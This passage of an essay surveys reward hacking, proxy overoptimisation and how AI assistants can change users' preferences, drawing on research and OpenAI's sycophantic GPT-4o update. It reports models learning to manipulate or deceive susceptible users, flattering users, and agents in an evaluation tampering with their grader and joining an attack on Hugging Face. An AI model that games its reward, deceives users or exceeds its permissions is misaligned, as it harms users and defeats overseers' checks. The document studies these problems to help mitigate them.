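The best place to stop is d = 5. At d = 10 all the benefit has gone, and any further optimisation leaves the model worse than it was at the start. These values of α and β make the arithmetic easy, but best-of-n sampling rarely reaches such a large d. Even the best of 60,000 answers has a d of only about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. For reinforcement learning, log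 d replaces the d inside the brackets.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model didn't exploit the proxy's mistakes any sooner.

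That finding may not hold for current systems. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas could break down once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and roughly 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Nobody has established how the agents acquired this behaviour, but they were clearly capable of trying to manipulate the grader.

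Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 32 answers and saw little change in disempowerment. By the formulas, picking the best of 32 corresponds to a d of about 1.6, so the test can't rule out an effect from heavier optimisation.

A gold model trained on ratings represents only the raters' judgments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, between what people choose and what they intend, which their experiments can't detect. Suppose the gold score in the table measures how much students like the assistant that evening, and their later welfare follows d(0.4 − 0.1d). Later welfare would then peak at d = 2, return to zero at d = 4 and fall to −0.5 at d = 5, where the ratings are highest. Nobody has measured such a curve for later welfare, so even a developer with a perfect model of the ratings wouldn't know whether training had already gone too far.

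### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

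This result comes from a simple model in which choosing an answer is like picking the largest of many random numbers from a bell curve, using only comparisons between pairs. Each extra comparison helps less than the one before. The formula implies that developers should increase K only in proportion to the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. To double K safely, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

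Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M as the number of comparisons, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score for the smallest proxy, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. ln M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two logarithmic formulas, but they show that returns diminish quickly. If the gain in gold score were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

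This gives developers a better idea of how far to optimise, but the experiments again used a gold model instead of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. The theory also assumes that, apart from random noise, the comparisons reflect the value the developer wants to raise. If raters can't tell which answer will teach the student to write, collecting a million comparisons instead of a thousand may not let the developer optimise any further towards that goal.

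### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a proxy that measures some of what a person values correctly and omits the rest. One of their examples is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include only the first two in the proxy, because diversity is hard to measure and community well-being extremely hard. Optimising this proxy improves the overall result at first and then makes it worse. The same happens with any other pair of the four.

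A version with two quantities shows why. Suppose an assistant's proxy counts the help it gives a student tonight, a, but not the practice the student gets, b. The student's welfare is a + b, and because time is limited, a² + b² can't exceed 100. As the assistant raises a, the most practice the student can get falls:

| Help tonight (a) | Practice (b) | Welfare (a + b) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
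| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Some help benefits the student more than the lost practice harms them, but the proxy keeps rewarding more help until the student gets no practice and ends up worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever this kind of optimisation settles on a final state, everything missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level.

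Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the final state is bad. People must value more of every attribute, and limited resources must force trade-offs between attributes. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must become impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each extra unit of something is worth less or takes more resources to produce than the last. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, the person ends up worse off however well the system optimises, and the lower the omitted attribute can fall, the worse the result.

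Long-run effects, which ratings mostly omit, often meet these conditions. The student has a limited number of evenings, and a skill can decline a long way before anyone notices. People born in 2150 compete with living people for some resources, and the worst outcome for humanity's future is extinction. But help doesn't always take time away from practice, since an assistant that finds a reference in seconds leaves more time for writing. The proxy may also include part of the long-run effect if raters think ahead. The theorem is a reason to worry about whatever their forecasts leave out, especially if training continues for a long time.

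### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues ask the stricter question of whether a proxy can ever be completely safe. They call a proxy unhackable if no policy change that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward.

In one example, a robot cleans three rooms of equal value. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, the robot may skip the kitchen, but a choice that improves the proxy never reduces the number of clean rooms. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both of the other rooms. Knowing that a proxy is incomplete is therefore not enough to tell whether improving it could leave fewer rooms clean.

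Even the safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can vary its probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Suppose one policy is best on both measures, scoring 10, and another is worst on both, scoring 0. A third policy scores 6 on the proxy but 4 on the true reward. Choosing between the best and worst policies by coin flip gives an average of 5 on both measures. Switching from the coin flip to the third policy then raises the proxy from 5 to 6 and lowers the true reward from 5 to 4. To rule out every such switch, each policy must have the same relative position between worst and best on both measures.

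The problem remains even among policies that already do well on the proxy. Restricting the system to a finite list of policies helps, because there is then nearly always an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies' patterns of behaviour do not all lie along a single line. However, a language model's probabilities can vary continuously, so developers don't normally choose from such a list.

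Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only fault is giving a low score to an excellent policy that training would never have found. A hackable proxy can therefore still be useful, but a developer who rewards an assistant for a narrow task, such as producing good essays, can't assume that a higher score will never conflict with what a student using it values more broadly. The proofs cover only environments with finitely many situations and actions.

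### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered this problem in a public product. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

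The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's test results before the launch had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This evidence was much like the signal OpenAI had just added to training, so it was likely to share that signal's flaws. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well.

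OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It first explained, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It then added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality even if users' ratings were good.

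OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed. The episode does show that people could prefer a model in tests that its developer decided within days was unacceptable. OpenAI could act quickly because flattery is easy to see in a conversation. A model that gradually stopped students from practising might have passed the new tests too.

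### Knowing when to stop

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives one argument for limiting optimisation. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, a system that optimises an imperfect objective over a very large range of outcomes will probably produce a catastrophic one. The usual limit is a KL penalty, which penalises the system for drifting from the starting model and was part of InstructGPT's training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this could depend on the training settings. They could tell when to stop because they had the gold score.

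A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee a small effect on people. Suppose an assistant coaches half the students who ask for an essay and writes the essay for the other half. If training makes it write every essay and changes nothing else, no student gets coaching any more. But the KL divergence for those requests is only ln 2, or about 0.69, roughly the same as the KL divergence from picking the best of four answers.

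Another defence is an ensemble, in which a developer trains several reward models and gives an answer a high reward only if they all score it highly. This helps against mistakes the models don't share. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in a 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Five reward models trained on the same evening's ratings could all score the finished essay higher, because those ratings contain no information about the following year.

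Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider a proxy that is correlated with the true reward while the system follows a base policy, such as typical human driving. In their traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs if a system optimised for speed makes commutes longer than they would be under normal driving. This standard is easier to meet than unhackability, and it sets a sensible minimum, that training shouldn't leave people worse off than they were with the original system. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy corrected with suitable feedback will meet this standard. But to apply it to the student, the developer would need to know how students' satisfaction with the original assistant was related to their later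 welfare, and how students fared with the new one.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should raise the final gold score by βd ln k, or about 1.2 when β is 0.1, d is 5 and k is 10. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Fresh ratings still measure only what raters can judge at the time, and the assistant may already have influenced those raters' preferences.

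Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly show that a person can keep benefiting from an incomplete proxy by updating it to include whatever matters most at the moment, provided the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can notice and respond. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so a year-long study of students' writing would come too late to guide most of them. Simulated hindsight would arrive sooner, but it relies on a world model, which is also a proxy that training can exploit.

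Each of these defences limits or corrects optimisation, but separate evidence is needed to show whether the limit is in the right place. Evidence about later welfare is delayed, and evidence about reflective values and the welfare of future generations may never be available.

### Whether learned trade-offs survive later selection

Even an assistant that has learned to balance a user's immediate request against the user's long-term skill may lose that balance. Developers continue to train their models, and they and their customers keep the versions that perform best. Brennan and colleagues model this process as evolution. In their model, many copies of an AI agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of these choices, and only the copies that make it reproduce.

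The population grows fastest in the long run if its copies choose each action as often as the environment rewards it. If an environment rewards the task 80% of the time, the best mix has 80% of copies choosing the task. An individual copy would do better by always choosing the task, but a population in which every copy did so would die out the first time the environment rewarded conduct instead. This result depends on all the copies facing the same outcome at once. If each copy faced a separate outcome, always choosing the task would be best.

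The agent doesn't need to know these frequencies in advance, because it can learn them by counting. Suppose an assistant starts with no preference between writing an essay and coaching, and then meets 100 students for whom people reward only coaching. Its developers next train it in an environment that rewards only finished essays. After n of these new cases, the model gives it a probability of writing the essay of

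(1 + n) / (102 + n)

At n = 12 this is about 11%, and at n = 100 it reaches 50%. Undoing the earlier lessons completely takes about as many cases as teaching them did, but the first lapse comes much sooner. Brennan and colleagues calculate the following numbers for an agent that starts with no preference, when someone checks one decision per case:

| Type of memory | Earlier lessons | New cases until it breaks the rule at least half the time | New cases until a first lapse is more likely than not |
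|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Remembers everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Remembers everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Remembers everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Gives each new case a 10% weight | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

A hundred times as many lessons delay the first lapse less than tenfold. With many copies in use, the first lapse comes sooner, because any one of them can break the rule. An agent that gives recent cases a fixed weight can lose what it learned earlier after seven new cases, no matter how much earlier teaching it had.

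Brennan and colleagues tested similar ideas on small neural networks, and say that their results don't establish how deployed language models behave. Old and new lessons also rarely conflict so cleanly in real training. The comparison is still useful for a developer who teaches an assistant to coach and then trains it further on solving problems correctly or pleasing users. If none of the later rewards depend on what students learn, the developer would need to continue testing for coaching and keep some of the original coaching examples in the training data.

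A fixed prohibition avoids this kind of erosion because later experience doesn't change it. Brennan and colleagues consider one worthwhile when a single violation would be disastrous, but they warn that experience can't correct a mistaken prohibition either. For example, a rule against ever writing an essay for a student would protect students' writing practice, but it would also deny help to a student who needed to spend the evening with a sick grandfather.

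## When the system changes the preferences it learns from

An assistant that someone talks to every day can change what that person wants. A student who gets a finished essay every week may come to see writing as a chore to leave to machines, while a student who gets coaching may come to enjoy it. A year later, both could sincerely give their assistants top ratings.

### A reward function that can change

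Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the reward function is fixed, to cover such cases. In their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person's reward function can change too. Each step works like this:

1. The world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
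2. The system takes an action a.
3. The world and the person move to new states s′ and θ′, with probability P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Because the reward function depends on θ, the same person can give the same event different scores at different times.

Suppose a news app serves a reader for ten days. It can keep showing the reader their usual content, or switch to other content that changes their taste straight away. These are the ratings per day:

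| | Usual content | Other content |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original reader | 6 | 2 |
| Changed reader | 3 | 9 |

If the app doesn't change the reader's taste, they rate the ten days at 60 points. If it does, they rate them at 90, so an app that maximises current approval will change the reader's taste. An app that maximises approval by the reader's original values won't, because the original reader would rate those days at only 20.

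Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The ratings alone can't settle such a case, because the table of ratings could be the same whether the other content is conspiracy theories or history for someone who had only read celebrity gossip.

The changed reader's score of 90 may not indicate a better outcome than the original reader's 60, because the changed reader may just rate more generously. A reward model captures only the gaps between the scores each reader gives, so it could show that the original reader prefers the usual content by 4 points and the changed reader prefers the other content by 6, but not that the changed reader is better off.

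### Whose ratings should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| Objective | What the system maximises | Does it reward influence? | Does it block growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each day's rating by the person as they are that day | Yes, if the changed person gives higher ratings | Only growth that lowers ratings |
| Final | Ratings of every day by the person at the end | Yes, even if the change comes on the last day | Only growth that lowers ratings |
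| Initial | Ratings of every day by the person at the start | Sometimes, as a side effect | Yes, if the original person would object |
| Natural shifts | Ratings by the person they would have become without the system | Sometimes, as a side effect | It gives no credit for growth that needs the system's help |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time ratings, with preferences developing just as they would have without the system | No | Yes, if growth needs the system's help |
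| Myopic | Today's rating | Yes, if the influence pays off today | Often, if growth takes time to pay off |
| Privileged | Ratings by the version of the person that the designer considers correct | Yes, if that version would approve | It depends on the designer's choice |
| ParetoUD | Improvements over doing nothing that no possible version of the person would reject | Only if every version accepts the result | Yes, if any version objects |

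With the real-time objective, the choice can depend on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose the other content takes four days to change the reader, who rates each of those days at 2. Over nine days, switching would total 53 points, compared with 54 for the usual content. Over ten days, it would total 62, compared with 60. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person's reward function if the change would raise the average reward in the long run. Their proof assumes that the person has two possible reward functions and can't change back, and that actions have predictable effects.

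Shortening the system's horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets attention on the first day but later makes readers trust the app less, so a system that looks only one day ahead has more reason to use it.

The final objective gives a system even more reason to change people. If the reader's taste changed only on the tenth day, the real-time total would be 9 × 2 + 9 = 27, and the app would leave the reader's taste alone. But a reader looking back with the new taste would rate all ten days at 9, for a total of 90. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to RLHF, in which people judge answers after reading them. A student's hindsight ratings have the same weakness if the assistant has changed the student's values during the year.

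Using the initial values instead would prevent the switch, but it could also leave the reader with content they no longer prefer. Suppose the reader would have come to prefer the other content after five days anyway. The initial objective would still favour the usual content for all ten days, and the reader's daily ratings would total 5 × 6 + 5 × 3 = 45. The natural-shifts objective would favour changing the content on the sixth day, which would raise the total to 75. So would the constrained real-time objective, if the content didn't affect when the reader changed. But neither would reward the app for helping someone develop a taste they wouldn't have developed alone, which is much of what a good teacher does.

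Even an objective based on a person's initial values can lead a system to change those values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, as his initial values favour. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

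Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, a cautious alternative that accepts an option only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as high as doing nothing. In the ten-day example, the original reader rates doing nothing 60 and the changed reader rates it 30. Switching content scores 20 and 90, so the original reader would reject it. Better-written versions of the usual content might score 70 and 40, which both would accept. However, when the possible versions of a person disagree strongly, the only acceptable option may be to do nothing.

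These comparisons assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action would change it. A real system would have to learn this, but the objectives would still conflict even if it succeeded.

### Choosing for a future self

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem in which people change themselves. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which they could not have learned without the experience, and also changes their core preferences or goals. Her main example is having a first child. Paul (2019) also imagines an invitation to become a vampire. You could know as much about being a vampire as any human can and still not know what it would be like for you.

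The choice to become a parent is a problem for expected utility theory. Someone who has never been a parent may not know how much they would value parenthood, and becoming a parent may change the values they would use to judge it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects replies from several philosophers who think Paul exaggerates people's ignorance of experiences they haven't had. Elizabeth Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling gives someone evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could build on babysitting to imagine parenthood. Paul replies to Harman that parenthood may not be transformative for someone with such similar experience.

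Sarah Moss defends Paul's claim with an argument about statistics. Suppose half of all people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who doesn't know whether they will have an epidural can't conclude that their chance is 50%. Unidentified traits could matter just as much, so even a system with reports from millions of parents might be unable to identify which of them a particular user resembles.

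Most of these replies are about what people can predict. Even perfect predictions would leave open which values a person should use to decide. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) addresses this question. In one example, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation work suits her present values better because it gives her more freedom. But police work would probably teach her to value conformity, and would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones.

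Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and to average their values using a weight for each self. In the news example, let w be the weight of the changed reader and 1 − w the weight of the original one. The average daily scores are

usual content: 6(1 − w) + 3w = 6 − 3w

other content: 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w

The other content wins if w is more than 0.4. This makes a vague disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose w. The second half of Pettigrew's book discusses how to set such weights, including whether people may give less weight to their more distant selves. The method also assumes that different selves' values can be put on a common scale, which he defends in a separate chapter.

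Two of his other cases show why relying on later approval is risky. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at about age 40. Waiting three months would remove the risk, and she strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceived now, she would probably love that child so much that she would be glad she hadn't waited. Her gladness would be sincere, but it seems a poor reason to conceive now.

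Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her current literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had. An assistant that learned from her later ratings could get a bad rating whether or not it encouraged her to write it.

### Learning, persuasion and manipulation

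The objectives above depend on whose ratings count, but people also care about how a preference changes. An assistant could make a student want coaching in at least three ways. It could give them relevant information, such as the fact that next year's course depends on essays. It could persuade them by arguing that writing helps people think, a reason they can examine and reject. Or it could manipulate them, for example by falsely claiming that all their classmates write their own essays, or by being friendly to a lonely student only when they practise.

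All three could raise the student's ratings of coaching by the same amount, so the conversation is better evidence than the ratings. A developer could check whether the assistant's claims were true and whether it told different students different things. The assistant could also disclose how it had tried to influence the student and ask whether they still wanted coaching. A change that depended on secrecy would probably not survive this disclosure, although people can keep a habit or a belief after learning that someone manipulated them.

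It is much harder to observe whether the student weighed an argument or just gave in to a confident tone. A true statement can also manipulate someone if it is chosen to frighten them or distract them from something more important. A system that checks only for lies would miss such cases.

Separating beliefs from preferences would also help. The student who wants coaching after hearing about next year's course may still have the same values as before. But Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods for learning rewards usually mix beliefs and preferences.

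To detect influence, Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's preferences develop with the system to how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe both for the same person. A randomised experiment could estimate the average effect, but it would not show whether the change was good, and the average could be small even if a few people were strongly affected.

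### Models that target susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom would approve of harmful behaviour. The models learned to manipulate or deceive these users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users in one setting were susceptible, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others appropriately.

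Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no deterioration. Adding safety data to training had limited benefits, and in some settings it made the models look safer on tests without removing the problem. Filtering out bad conversations helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

These experiments included no real users, so they can't show how often this would happen in practice. They are also better evidence that models learn to exploit users' existing weaknesses than that models permanently change what users value. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but their method was too unstable to show whether longer horizons made manipulation worse.

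### The lock-in hypothesis

An AI system that influences many users can also affect what future systems learn. Suppose a model picks up a popular opinion from its users, repeats it back to them and makes them more confident in it. Developers then train the next model on what those users say. One ProgressGym task simulated such a loop, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it could entrench false beliefs or harmful values.

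In the mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. An AI system combines their beliefs and reports the result, which they then use to update those beliefs. The report partly repeats what they told the system, but they treat it as independent evidence and so count the same evidence more than once.

Suppose there are N − 1 people and one AI system. The system gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's confidence a weight of λ₂. A round trip through the system multiplies everyone's confidence by

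(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the result is 0.25, so each echo is weaker than the last and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the result is 4, so the echoes grow much faster than the evidence and the group becomes certain of a false answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that the dividing line between these outcomes is 1.

The result doesn't mean every popular chatbot will cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking or an AI system's independent knowledge could counteract the loop. The model also assumes there is a correct answer. It can explain how people might become too sure of a factual belief that affects their values, but it doesn't define what it would mean for a value to be false.

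Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the same language model played everyone, and the simulated people received no new evidence from outside the group.

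The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo.

They also looked at what happened when the site introduced new versions of the models. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates they could study, although for one version the result depended on which measure they used. They then analysed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between users. All six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

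Qiu and colleagues describe this as early-stage evidence and say they don't know why variety fell. People may have started using new versions of the chatbot for different tasks, and the topics they raise with it may not reflect what they believe. The data give some reason to investigate the loop, but they don't show that it has locked in anyone's values.

### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, and that developers should govern this influence rather than try to eliminate it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A system would try to increase a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

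- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't cause too much conflict between the person's layers of preference.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end, the person shouldn't be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would be under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the system shouldn't be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
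- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These constraints leave a lot undecided, as the news example shows. Reflective endorsement uses the reader's preferences at the end, so the changed reader would endorse the switch. The final objective has the same weakness. Inner coherence doesn't help much either, since people can resolve a conflict in either direction. The student could become more coherent by resisting the temptation to hand over essays or by no longer caring about learning.

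Bounded influence could stop the switch, but Kanwal and Tran's formulas don't quite match their aim. The formula meant to limit the speed of change instead limits the distance from the baseline at each step. If 0 represents the original reader's preferences, 1 represents the changed reader's, and the baseline stays at 0, a limit of 0.5 would allow an overnight jump to 0.5 but not gradual growth to 0.6 over ten years.

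A second limit adds up the distance over time, so a lasting change of 0.1 would use up a budget of 5 in 50 days. The formulas also compare average preferences, so a system that was equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes could appear to have no influence. The definition of influence that Carroll and colleagues use would detect this, because it compares the probabilities of all the ways a person's preferences might develop. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a starting point, and these problems look fixable. Choosing the baseline is harder. They suggest comparing an educational system to a human tutor, but recognise that leaving someone alone is a poor standard if that person has an addiction.

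Epistemic integrity is the most useful constraint for telling learning from manipulation, at least when the facts are clear. It would rule out the lie about the student's classmates and allow the truth about next year's course. But it applies only to factual errors, so it would not rule out flattery or repetition that changed what someone valued without misleading them. Empowerment also gives some guidance, because a student who learns to write can choose whether to use an assistant later, while one who never learns may have to use one. However, many worthwhile choices, such as becoming a parent, close off other options.

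Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always satisfies it, but their own constraints don't provide a general criterion for good change either. They acknowledge that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. Their proposal could still help developers reject some bad changes and state the value judgements behind their other decisions.

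Some of those judgements could come from the person whose preferences will change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. Giang expects that spending more time with his friend Gail would change him in this way. A system that helped him make this change would be acting on a wish he already had. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent such wishes, but they suggest extending it so that people can evaluate changes in their own reward functions.

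Asking for permission works best when people understand the change they are agreeing to, and Paul's examples suggest that they sometimes can't. They may also change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Obeying her would make her first request useless, but refusing would overrule what she wants now. The student could create the same conflict by asking the assistant in September never to write essays, then asking for one the night before a deadline.

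## How a learned notion of long-term value could be checked

Suppose an assistant turns down the student's request for an essay and offers coaching instead. It may have learned what serves students later in life, or only that this answer scores well on its developer's tests. To find out which, the developer needs a measure that training hasn't already pushed up, such as a writing test that wasn't used to reward the assistant. They also need to decide beforehand which result would count against the assistant, because almost any result can look like success afterwards, and to get the answer while they can still change or withdraw the assistant. OpenAI's user trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update was quick, but it wasn't independent of the training signal.

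A developer can meet these requirements much better for some kinds of long-term value than for others:

| Target | Independent measure | Result that would count against the system | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's later welfare | Writing tests, health records or questionnaires kept out of training | Users do worse than a randomly chosen comparison group | After months or decades |
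| Values on reflection | What people conclude after studying a question and arguing about it | People reject the conclusion that the system predicted for them | After days for a small question, never for complete reflection |
| Welfare of future generations | Nothing direct, only stand-ins such as water supplies or extinction risk | The system ignores a known harm, or irrelevant details change its answer | At once for an inconsistent answer, after decades for the harm |

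A developer could test a system by having it predict what a class will think about AI-written essays after a week of reading and discussion, then asking the class. If the prediction is wrong, the system misjudged the effect of that week. If the prediction is right, the system could still be wrong about what the class would believe after a year of thought or a different reading list. Consistency tests are even more limited. They can show that a system's advice about future generations is unreliable if it changes with an irrelevant detail, such as the sweatshirt a character wears in the test scenario, but a system that always ignored future generations would pass.

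### The cost of waiting

The most direct check on long-term welfare is to randomly assign people to different assistants and measure how they are doing later. Suppose the developer wants to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two groups. If welfare scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the better group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 51.4% of the time. A difference that small would hardly matter to one user, but it could matter a lot across hundreds of millions of users.

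Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is then

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. If 30% of participants drop out, the developer has to recruit about 9,000 per group. Measuring everyone's welfare at the start reduces the number. If scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.8, about 2,300 people per group are enough. Over several years the correlation will probably weaken, and at 0.5 the developer needs about 4,700.

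Averages are also a poor way to find serious harm to a few people. If an assistant lowers the welfare of one user in 50 by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 39,000 people per group, so the developer should also look at the people who are doing worst.

If a study of this size finds no difference, a large average effect is unlikely for those people, on that measure, over that period. A slower harm could still appear later.

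When a study does find a difference, the developer has to work out what caused it. Denton and colleagues point out that long-run outcomes are hard to attribute to particular model behaviours, because many other things in users' lives affect them. Random assignment balances those influences between the groups, but two assistants usually differ in several ways at once. For example, one may coach more, flatter less and answer more slowly. The developer can vary coaching and flattery separately, which makes four groups, and estimate both effects from the same 12,600 or so people. But testing whether coaching works only without flattery takes about four times as many people, if the gap between coaching's effects with and without flattery is also 0.05 standard deviations.

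The developer may have retired the model by the time the results arrive. Keeping an old version running for the study solves the scientific problem, but the developer then learns about an assistant that few people still use. It is more useful to study a behaviour that later models will share, such as asking for the student's own draft first. Even then, the developer has to assume that students will respond the same way when the next model does it. Denton and colleagues add that such evidence usually emerges after developers have built a model, and rarely affects how they train or evaluate the next one.

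### Testing on what has already happened

Developers can avoid some of the wait by using data from people whom researchers have already followed over time. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Global Flourishing Study is collecting such data from about 200,000 people in 22 countries. A developer could show a system people's earlier answers and ask it to predict their later ones, which must also be missing from its training data. Its predictions should at least be more accurate than assuming that everyone's answers will stay the same.

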